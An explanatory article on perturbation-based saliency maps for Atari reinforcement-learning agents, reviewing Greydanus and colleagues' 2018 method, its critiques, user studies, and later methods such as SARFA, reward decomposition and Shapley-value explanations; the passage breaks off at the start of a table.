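# Explainable reinforcement learning and perturbation saliency for Atari agents

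## How blurring part of a game screen measures what an agent uses

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) studies methods for explaining the decisions, values or behaviour of agents trained by reward. As such an agent acts in its environment, a training algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can work out its strategy by reading its weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on XRL. Some methods explain an agent's whole strategy, while others explain a stretch of its play or a single action in a particular situation.

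Perturbation saliency explains single actions of agents that play from images. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region of an Atari game screen, measured how much the agent's outputs changed, and repeated this across the screen. They drew the results as a saliency map, a heatmap that shows how much each region affects the output. Later papers, including Huber, Limmer and André's *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), also call the method Noise Sensitivity. Many researchers have read these heatmaps as evidence of an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), argued that the maps are not strong enough evidence for this.

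### The agent and its outputs

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console, are a common testbed for agents that learn from pixels. At each time step, the agent receives the screen and picks one of 3 to 18 joystick actions, depending on the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, the agent has four actions: do nothing, fire, move right, and move left.

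The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it observes into probabilities over these actions. Its value is its estimate of future reward from the present situation. Distant rewards usually count for less than near ones in this estimate. A Q-value is the estimated future reward if the agent takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. When the ball in Breakout is about to drop past the paddle, the Q-value of moving towards it should be well above the Q-value of moving away. The value is the average of the actions' Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action.

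Some agents output only Q-values, but Greydanus and colleagues studied actor-critic agents trained with A3C, an algorithm introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016). The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value estimate. The training algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline, making an action more probable if it led to more reward than the critic predicted. In practice, the actor and critic are outputs of a single network and share all its layers except the last.

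The policy output starts as a list of logits, raw scores with one number per action. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

probability of action a = exp(zₐ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor. This property matters for the saliency score.

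The networks in the 2018 paper take one frame at a time. Greydanus and colleagues converted each frame to grey, halved its resolution, cropped it to the 80×80 pixels of the playing area and scaled the brightness to between 0 and 1. Four convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, feed into an LSTM, a recurrent layer of 256 units that carries information from one time step to the next. For a game with n actions, a final layer outputs n logits and the value. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the agent can get the ball's velocity only from its recurrent memory.

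### Earlier tools and the trouble with gradients

Before 2018, the most common way to follow an agent was to plot its reward over the course of training. This curve shows that the agent is improving but not how. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each of 120,000 game states. They mapped these with t-SNE, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional data so that similar items land close together. They then coloured the points by hand-made features, such as the player's position or the number of lives left, which let them interpret clusters of states and trace how play moved between them. Greydanus and colleagues thought the insights valuable but objected that t-SNE clusters mean little to anyone without a background in machine learning. They also wanted to know how a given image influences a given decision,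 which the clusters do not show.

Jacobian saliency comes closer to that. It takes the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) applied it to the driving game Enduro and overlaid the absolute derivatives on the frames in red. For the value, the red was concentrated on the road near the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the points display. For the advantage (the Q-value of an action minus the value of the situation), there was little red on an empty road and more when a car was immediately in front.

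Those pictures are easy to read, but they show two moments of one game. In a 2017 workshop version of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues reported that gradient maps became difficult to interpret when they visualised entire games. A gradient identifies the change to the input that would raise an output fastest. They explained that this change may have no physical meaning, because each pixel can vary independently of its neighbours. It can make the image less like anything the game would draw, rather than move a ball or remove a brick.

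Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tested several gradient methods on four agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients showed the important features mixed with a lot of noise, much as Greydanus and colleagues had said. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave stable and legible maps for all the agents. The criticism of the plain Jacobian therefore holds, but it looks overstated when applied to gradient methods in general. Both groups compared the maps by eye. In the notebook behind the 2018 paper's side-by-side picture, Greydanus (2017) multiplied each map by a hand-set brightness factor, using 1 and 15 for the actor and critic Jacobian maps and 200 and 100 for the blur maps. Such a comparison can show which map is easier to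 read, but not which has more fidelity, meaning which better matches what the network's output depends on.

### From a blur to a heatmap

The method needs two versions of the current frame: the original, I, and a copy, A, to which a Gaussian blur of width 3 has spread each pixel's brightness over its neighbours. It also needs a mask, M, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask is a round bump centred on the pixel under test, with a variance of 25, hence a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the centre of the bump has weight 1, the weight is about 0.61 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.14 at 10. The perturbed frame, I′, blends the two versions pixel by pixel:

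I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

The result is almost entirely the blurred copy near the chosen pixel and the unchanged original far from it. If the ball in Pong is there, its bright pixels blur into a smudge, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as making the policy less certain of where the ball is.

Next the network runs twice, on I and on I′. Write z for the logits from the original frame and z′ for those from the perturbed one. The policy score of the location is half the squared distance between them:

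S = ½‖z − z′‖² = ½[(z₁ − z′₁)² + … + (zₙ − z′ₙ)²]

The value score has the same form, with one number in place of n:

S(value) = ½(V − V′)²

Repeating the procedure with the mask at other locations fills in the map. Greydanus and colleagues then enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the game screen and added it to one colour channel, usually blue for the policy and red for the value.

Squaring removes the sign, so a bright red patch shows that blurring changed the value estimate, but not whether the estimate rose or fell. Blue measures squared changes in logits, while red measures squared changes in expected reward, and each colour has its own brightness factor. A patch that looks more red than blue is therefore no evidence that the critic depends on it more than the actor does. Scores are also hard to compare across games, because the policy score sums over 18 actions in one game and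 4 in another.

The computation needed for a map depends on how many locations are tested. Testing every pixel of an 80×80 frame would take 6,400 perturbed passes through the network. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 perturbed passes, plus one on the original frame. At this rate, each of the 2,000-frame episodes they made into videos takes 512,000 perturbed passes. Each pass yields both logits and value, so a single sweep can produce both the actor and critic maps. A public re-implementation, xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses a single sweep, whereas Greydanus and colleagues' notebook scores the actor and critic in separate sweeps. A Jacobian map needs one forward and one backward pass for each output. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari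 Agents*, say the blur method takes a lot of computation, though they find its images clearer than Jacobian maps.

Huber and colleagues timed the method on a different type of Atari agent, using one graphics card. A map took 22.84 seconds with a blur at every pixel and 2.62 seconds with one at every third pixel. Scaling those figures to every fifth pixel gives roughly a second per frame, so an episode of 2,000 frames would take more than half an hour.

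The coarse grid loses relatively little detail because each measurement already blurs nearby pixels together, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If a ball and a paddle are only a few pixels apart, the same blur covers both, and the map cannot be used to tell which of them changed the logits.

### Why a blur, and what the score approximates

A simpler test would cover each region with a grey square, as earlier work on image classifiers had done. But the square also adds a new colour and four sharp edges, so a change in the output could come from either the missing content or the added square. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of pasting grey onto an image and making a classifier more confident that it shows an elephant. A blur adds no hard edges and takes its colours from the surroundings. It still produces frames that the game could never draw, which critics later objected to.

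Greydanus and colleagues also connect their score to the gradient they criticise. Let d = I′ − I be the change that the blur makes to the image, and J the Jacobian of the logits, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel. For a small change, calculus gives

z′ − z ≈ J d, and therefore S ≈ ½‖J d‖²

This is a directional gradient, which measures how fast the logits change as the image moves towards its blurred version. An ordinary gradient covers all directions in pixel space, including meaningless ones, while the blur restricts it to a direction that corresponds to a visible loss of detail in one place. The authors hypothesize that this is why their maps are easier to interpret, but they ran no experiment that isolates its effect.

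Under this approximation, the score depends on both the network's sensitivity and the size of d, which is largest where the picture has strong contrast. They do not discuss this consequence. If the network is equally sensitive to two objects, the one that contrasts more with its background will get the higher score. In a patch of uniform brightness, the blur changes nothing, so d and the score are both zero, even if a move is safe precisely because that patch is empty.

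### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent has three actions with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the current frame. Its input includes the game's points display, as was the case for Wang and colleagues' agents.

| Frame | Logits | Action probabilities | Policy score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | – |
| Ball blurred | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.625 |
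| Points display blurred | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.5 |

Blurring the ball lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 0.5, so S = ½(1² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.625. The agent's most probable action changes from the first to the second. Blurring the points display raises every logit by 1, so S = ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5. The action probabilities do not change, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. The map would still show the points display as more than twice as salient as the ball.

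A3C's training does not rule out such shifts. It adjusts the policy output only through the action probabilities, so nothing keeps the general level of the logits steady from one frame to the next. Greydanus and colleagues could have avoided the problem by comparing probabilities, but they explain in a footnote that they chose logits because the maps came out sharper. Sharper maps are easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful to what the agent uses. To avoid the problem, later methods score the effect on the chosen action specifically.

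### Information already in memory

The perturbation changes only the current frame, leaving the earlier frames and the LSTM state that the network computed from them unchanged. In xaitk-saliency's code, every blurred version of a frame enters the network with the same stored LSTM state.

An agent may use an object that has low saliency, because saliency measures only how much the output changes when the object is blurred in one frame, given what the agent's memory already holds. When a ball crosses an empty part of the Pong screen in a straight line, its positions in the last few frames determine where it must be now, and the memory may already hold its position and velocity. Blurring the ball in the present frame then removes only redundant information, so the logits may hardly change. The same agent might have played badly if the ball had been missing from every frame.

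Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged that memory matters and made a preliminary attempt to measure it. They shrank the LSTM's whole state vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed, since the vector's entries have no position on the screen and can't be blurred. For Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked immediately before the ball reached the paddle, while for SpaceInvaders they found no clear pattern. They cautioned that just before the ball arrives, the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance, whether of memory or of the image. Because the test scales all 256 entries together, it can at best show when the memory matters, not whether the agent was using the ball's velocity, the paddle's position or something else.

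## What the 2018 saliency maps showed researchers and non-experts

### Three agents that played well

Greydanus and colleagues began with agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout that scored well above human baselines after 40 million frames of training. They made saliency videos of three episodes, watched them, and noted whatever stood out, without counting how often any pattern occurred. They wrote that an agent "attends" to a region when that region's saliency is high. The strategies they described are their interpretation of the saliency scores and the play.

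The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Before they saw the saliency maps, the researchers thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps led them to a different explanation. While the agent positioned its paddle for an approaching ball, saliency was high on the paddle and low almost everywhere else, even on the ball. After the shot, saliency centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting Pong's determinism by using a learned, precise series of actions that almost always won the point, so it had little need to watch the ball. This would mean that the agent had overfit to one opponent.

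Determinism is only one possible explanation for the low score measured on the ball. In their workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues wrote that this was "probably" why the agent ignored the rest of the screen, but they dropped the "probably" in the 2018 paper. An agent that already held the ball's path in memory could produce the same map while relying on the ball throughout. Their memory test fits this alternative but is too preliminary to establish it. Deflecting the ball mid-rally would help separate the two explanations, because an agent replaying a fixed series of actions should miss it, but the paper reports no such test.

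Their account of the moment after the kill shot is also incomplete. They say it makes sense that saliency leaves the paddles, because neither paddle can now change the outcome. This could explain why the critic depends on the ball, whose position determines how soon the point will come. It would not explain high saliency for the actor, because none of its actions makes a difference by then.

In Space Invaders, the authors could see that the agent did something like aiming, but not whether it was targeting single aliens or firing at dense clusters. In the videos, the actor's map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien, which the authors interpreted as anticipation of the reward. They called this a sophisticated aiming strategy. If they are right, the alien highlighted by the actor's map should be the next one shot at more often than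 chance would predict. They could have counted how often this happened in their videos, but they give only example frames. They admit that one of these is hard to interpret because the critic's map also highlights an alien that the agent has just destroyed.

Strong Breakout agents often hit the ball repeatedly at one part of the brick wall until it breaks through. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, removing bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. They had expected likely tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and remain so. In their example, the critic's map is almost blank at first. Twenty frames later it highlights the far left of the wall, and it keeps doing so for another 70 frames.

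This is evidence that the critic's estimate of future reward came to depend on that part of the wall, as it might if the agent had learned that a nearly finished tunnel is worth a lot. It does not show that the actor was aiming there. A separate saliency map of a Breakout actor showed high saliency on the ball and paddle. Atrey and colleagues later moved the tunnel to test the claim about aiming, and the saliency did not reliably move with it.

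Greydanus (2017) recalls in a blog post that the team guessed what the three agents were doing before seeing any saliency maps, and that all three turned out to be doing something different. This is evidence that the team did not see only what they expected, but it does not show that their second interpretation was right. An appendix to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* lists eight claims that the 2018 paper makes about these agents. Six of them are explanations of behaviour, and the 2018 paper supports none of the eight with an experiment.

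### Maps over 40 million frames of training

The researchers also saved copies of each network every ten million frames and mapped them all on the same frames from the fully trained agent's games, so any difference between maps of the same frame comes from the network. The drawback is that the less-trained networks are mapped on situations they would seldom reach in their own play.

For Breakout, the untrained network's saliency was spread over the screen. With training, the actor's saliency settled on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner, where the tunnel was. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents had high saliency on the shield in front of the ship, and the authors thought these agents were firing upwards without aiming. Later maps highlighted individual enemies, including the high-value ship that crosses the top of the screen. The Pong maps shifted only slightly,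 towards the ball. This shift seems to conflict with the claim that the trained agent barely attends to the ball. Both can be true at different moments in a rally, but then the conclusion depends heavily on which frame is examined.

Other researchers have since measured such changes over many frames. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) followed six training runs of a Breakout agent that outputs Q-values, using a method that traces an output back through the network's layers to assign relevance to each pixel. The share of relevance on the ball rose first, then the share on the paddle, and after about 50 of 200 training epochs, the share on the cleared columns at the sides of the wall. This order matches the 2018 pictures, although the agent and the maps were of different types.

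Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used the blur method. They trained 540 agents on six Atari games with PPO, another actor-critic algorithm, and compared the agents' maps with a model of where expert human players look. The average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. Agents that differed only in their random seed had very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.92, so the maps in such studies are unlikely to be quirks of a single training run. Similarity to human gaze also correlated with game score (0.81 on average), but both increase with training, so this does not show that looking where humans look caused the better play.

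The training algorithm matters more than the random seed. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared four algorithms on Breakout. In all four, saliency moved from the bricks and the points display to the ball and paddle before scores improved much. The two algorithms that learn Q-values ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20% for the two actor-critic algorithms. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the Q-value agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. A map of one A3C agent is therefore weak evidence about how Breakout agents in general play.

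### A cue planted at the top of the screen

Nobody knew what information the strong agents relied on, so there was no way to check whether their saliency maps were accurate. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents for which the researchers themselves had chosen the main source of information.

The researchers took a strong agent as the expert and added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, one for each action, with only the pixel for the expert's most probable action lit. They then trained new "overfit" agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way, but their hint pixels held random values, so they had to work out the expert's choice from the ball, the paddle and the rest of the game. Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the two kinds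 of agent apart by watching them play, but they could with the saliency maps. In all three games, saliency was high on the hint pixels for the overfit agents but not for the controls.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the authors knew in advance what each map ought to show, and a method that only highlighted conspicuous objects would have failed. The control agents strengthen it because their screens also had hint pixels, so the difference between the maps must come from what the networks had learned. The authors don't report scrambling the overfit agents' hints during play to check that their scores collapsed, which would have been a further test. The overfit agents may not have relied on the hints alone, since their maps also highlighted the ball in some frames.

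The test was also easy. Hint pixels are isolated marks in a fixed place, and each gives the correct action. A method that finds them may still be unable to distinguish an agent that aims at aliens from one that sprays shots, because the same aliens matter to both and the difference is in how each agent uses them. The agents had also learned by imitating an expert, not from reward, so the experiment does not show how often reward-trained agents pick up such shortcuts. In the workshop version, the authors called the example "contrived".

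*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a natural case in agents trained by reward on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog. Blur maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, which change as the player advances, so an agent could use them to recall what to do next on a familiar level. Most of the evidence that the scoreboard was doing harm came from two follow-up experiments. In the first, an agent that saw only the scoreboard could still be trained to the same reward on the training levels. In the second, covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

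### Whether the maps help people without training

Greydanus and colleagues also wanted their maps to be useful to non-experts. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students answered multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

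| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11) | 58.1% (18) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

The number of students who chose the correct answer rose by seven. Before they saw the maps, 67.7% said the overfit agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions, and afterwards the same percentage, or 21 students, said it mainly used the hint pixels. Since 18 students chose the control agent as more robust, at least three identified the cue without drawing the intended conclusion from it.

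Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps. Some of the change could have come from seeing the same agents again, or from students guessing that the new videos were meant to change their minds. The maps are the more likely cause, because students generally wrote that they had switched after seeing the overfit agent attend to "the green dots". However, the survey covers only one pair of agents in one game, and the overfit agent's fault is easy to recognise once it is highlighted.

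*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) used a harder test of understanding, asking people to predict an agent's next move. It tested object saliency, which covers a whole detected object with the background colour and measures the change in Q-value. Forty participants watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Each clip stopped just before a crucial move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the object saliency maps for the same frames. Those with maps predicted the move correctly 58.0% of the time and those with screenshots 56.5%, not a significant difference.

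Results varied widely between clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. The agent went towards the pellets, as 60% of the map group predicted, while 75% of the screenshot group predicted the cherry. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The map group had less information about the game, because the maps omitted the maze walls and did not identify the objects. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of picture are complementary, but did not test a group that had both. They also suspect that participants needed more practice. In a separate task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

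The two studies are compatible. Students used the maps to spot a planted fault, but the maps were no better overall than screenshots for predicting ordinary play. Only Iyer and colleagues used a comparison group.

### Agents that played badly

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps for debugging. Their A3C agents never passed human baselines in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite, or Enduro. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between floating platforms, saliency was high on the goal at the top of the screen and low on the platform where the agent was about to land. In Enduro, it was high on the distant mountains, which the researchers suppose served as a landmark for steering, and low on a car the agent needed to avoid.

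"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" investigates Ms. Pac-Man in the most depth. Several partly trained agents had high saliency on the corridors, whose appearance changes as the player eats the dots, and low saliency on both the ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggested that the agents were using the emptied corridors to track their own position. The maps were useful here because they prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that an agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They concluded that the reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that ghosts are dangerous. Testing this diagnosis would have required adding a penalty, retraining the agent and seeing whether it began to avoid ghosts, but the paper reports no such experiment.

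Guo and colleagues reached a different diagnosis for their own Ms. Pac-Man agents. They collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life and found that the blur maps resembled human gaze more closely in these frames than in ordinary play. In one example, saliency was high on both Ms. Pac-Man and the ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost. The researchers classed this as a bad decision made with good perception. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the maps resembled human gaze less before a death than at other times, which the researchers interpreted as a failure to pick out the relevant objects. Their agents had a different training algorithm, so these results do not refute the 2018 diagnosis, but they show that agents can also fail at Ms. Pac-Man without ignoring the ghosts.

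## Later methods for explaining actions, values and rewards

High saliency on a ghost does not show whether the ghost counted for or against the chosen move, or what reward the agent expected. Researchers have since developed methods to answer these narrower questions, as well as tests to check whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned.

### Why did the agent choose this action?

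Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, kept the blur for Atari games but replaced the score. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to leave out two kinds of feature that earlier maps include. They illustrate both with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so both perturbation saliency and object saliency mark it. Removing one of the black pawns makes a different move more attractive without affecting the bishop move, and perturbation saliency marks the pawn too.

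SARFA first applies softmax to the Q-values, before and after the perturbation, and takes the drop in the chosen action's share:

Δp = P(chosen action, original) − P(chosen action, perturbed)

This is the specificity term. It is zero if the perturbation shifts all Q-values equally, as removing the white queen roughly does. For the relevance term, SARFA drops the chosen action and applies softmax to the others alone. It then computes D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the perturbed distribution over those other actions departs from the original one:

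K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

K is 1 if the balance among the other actions stays the same, and it falls towards 0 as that balance changes. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The logits in the earlier three-action example can stand in for Q-values. Blurring the ball cuts the first action's probability from 0.67 to 0.33, so Δp is about 0.33. The relative probabilities of the other two actions change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.82 and 0.18, so D_KL is about 0.02 and K is about 0.98. The ball's score is therefore about 0.50. Blurring the points display raises every logit by 1, so Δp and the score are both zero, whereas the 2018 formula ranked the display well above the ball.

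The new score is sensitive to the units of reward because it uses a softmax. If all the Q-values in this example were ten times larger, the ball would score almost 1 instead of 0.50, although the agent would make the same choices. Δp is negative whenever a perturbation makes the chosen action more probable, but Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, so their maps can't show a feature that counted against the choice, such as a ghost in the agent's path. They acknowledge that removing pieces can't reveal the importance of an empty square, and that testing features one at a time ignores interactions between them.

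To find out whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players, with ratings of 1600 to 2000, fifteen puzzles to solve. Each puzzle came either with no map or with one of three kinds:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Perturbation saliency | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

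The paper's text describes object saliency as marginally better than no map, but its table shows it 32 percentage points lower. The table also doesn't match the introduction's claim that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% over existing approaches. If the table is right, showing a poor map is worse than showing no map because it draws attention to the wrong pieces.

The study measures how useful each map is as a hint, since a player who knows which pieces matter has less to search. It does not measure understanding of the engine, and neither does a second test, in which SARFA's maps agreed closely with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles (an area under the curve of 0.92, where chance would give 0.5). Huber and colleagues object that the second test measures agreement with human reasoning, not fidelity to the agent's. For Atari, Puri and colleagues offered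 only side-by-side pictures.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Huber and colleagues compared SARFA and perturbation saliency with three methods from image classification. Occlusion Sensitivity covers a square patch with one colour and measures the output for the chosen action. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the outputs obtained while it was visible. LIME divides the image into segments, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results. They ran all five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games: Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders.

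The first check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, working down from the output layer, and makes a new map at each stage. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal. Most of the methods passed, but perturbation saliency changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the network's internal features into preferences between actions.

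Huber and colleagues tried two fixes. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action's output, instead of summing squared changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The sum is probably less sensitive to that layer because, with random, independent output weights, it is on average proportional to the squared change in the layer below. A region that strongly disturbs the layer below will therefore score highly whatever the output layer has learned. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of scores that combine all actions. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on every layer and still mislead.

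The second test, the insertion metric, is closer to a measure of fidelity. It starts from a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step, it records the network's output for the action the agent originally chose. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues used two kinds of cover, black and random noise, and two outputs: the Q-value, which includes how good the situation is, and the advantage, which isolates the preference for the action. These are some of the average areas, with randomly generated maps as the baseline:

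| Game, cover and output | Occlusion | Perturbation saliency | SARFA | RISE | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, black, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, black, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite, noise, advantage | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

No method was best on every measure. With a black cover, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, while Occlusion Sensitivity did well for the Q-value. LIME was best on most measures in Breakout. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored better than all five methods for the advantage under noise, but the scores varied so much between states that these small gaps mean little. The other methods regularly highlighted the in-game score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. This fits the three-action example, since the score reflects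 how well the game is going more than which way to move.

The type of cover mattered as much as the method. SARFA originally made its maps with black circles. When Huber and colleagues used blurring instead, its advantage score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from −0.74 to 1.12 in the test with noise but fell from 1.70 to 0.23 in the test with black. Each map shows sensitivity to one way of altering the image, and a different way can produce a different ranking of the same pixels.

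Two details of the benchmark limit the conclusions it supports about particular methods. The researchers tuned each method on ten states but allowed only settings that produced a map within three seconds. For perturbation saliency, this excluded a finer setting that took 5.79 seconds and scored 3.08 in tuning, against 0.94 for the best permitted one. Their appendix also defines K in SARFA's formula as the raw divergence, whereas Puri and colleagues define it as 1/(1 + D_KL). Under the appendix's definition, a perturbation would score higher for disturbing the other actions, and the ball in the three-action example would score about 0.04. If the benchmark's code follows the appendix, the researchers tested a different method from the published SARFA.

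The agents also differed from the actor-critic agents of 2018 in that they were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output only Q-values. All of a DQN's Q-values tend to rise when the situation improves, so a score that sums over them mixes how good the situation is with which action the agent prefers. The calculation about random output weights also applies to an actor's logits, but the benchmark included no actor-critic agents.

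### Which rewards does the agent expect?

A saliency map locates information on the screen but doesn't show what the agent stands to gain or lose. Reward decomposition does this by splitting the Q-value. The designer divides the reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type *c*. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

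In an invented example, an agent values attacking a fort at 70 and attacking a tank at 60. The totals show only a slight preference for the fort. Suppose the fort's 70 consists of 120 for enemy damage and −50 for harm to allies, while the tank's 60 consists of 65 and −5. The agent is then accepting much more harm to allies in exchange for more enemy damage, and a bar chart of the components shows this trade-off. Reward decomposition requires rewards that fall into meaningful types, and the agent, or a separate model of it, has to learn the components.

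Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested these bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no training in AI. Two of the researchers, Dodge and Fern, had also worked on the 2018 Atari paper. The team built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects at each turn, and trained the agent with six types of reward. They made separate saliency maps for each reward bar by making meaningful changes to the game, such as removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%.

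The control group saw only the game, a second group also saw the maps, a third also saw the bars, and a fourth saw both. Participants predicted the agent's choice at 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw the actual choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, participants who had seen bars scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = .012), while the effect of maps was not significant (p = .086). The evidence is therefore stronger for the bars than for the maps.

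The bars also showed a flaw that watching the game would not reveal. The trained agent never seemed to attack allies when it had another option, yet it predicted large penalties for harming them, even when it was attacking enemies. This happened because the training algorithm had learned the value of a policy that sometimes acted at random and hit allies by accident. Eight participants noticed the unwarranted predictions, and all eight had seen the bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, and ten of these had seen maps. Since half of all participants saw maps, this is only weak evidence that the maps helped.

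Participants' accuracy in predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next and did not improve with practice. At three decisions, the group shown both maps and bars did worst and the control group did best. Showing both added more time than the sum of what each added alone, and participants in that group ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. As in Iyer and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, explanations did not reliably help people predict the next move, even when they helped people describe the agent.

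### How do features affect actions, returns and predictions?

The methods above perturb one region or object at a time, so they can miss features that matter only in combination. If either of two features is enough to identify the right action, removing just one changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of features. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output being explained when features are revealed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

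Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply the idea separately to an agent's choice of action, to the return it actually obtains, and to a prediction of that return. They call the framework SVERL. One of their examples is a vehicle that reads a direction and a distance from road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. Each move costs 1 and arrival earns 10. Turning left at the first junction would have led to the destination by an equally long route. At that junction, the values are:

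| Quantity | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Credit to each feature |
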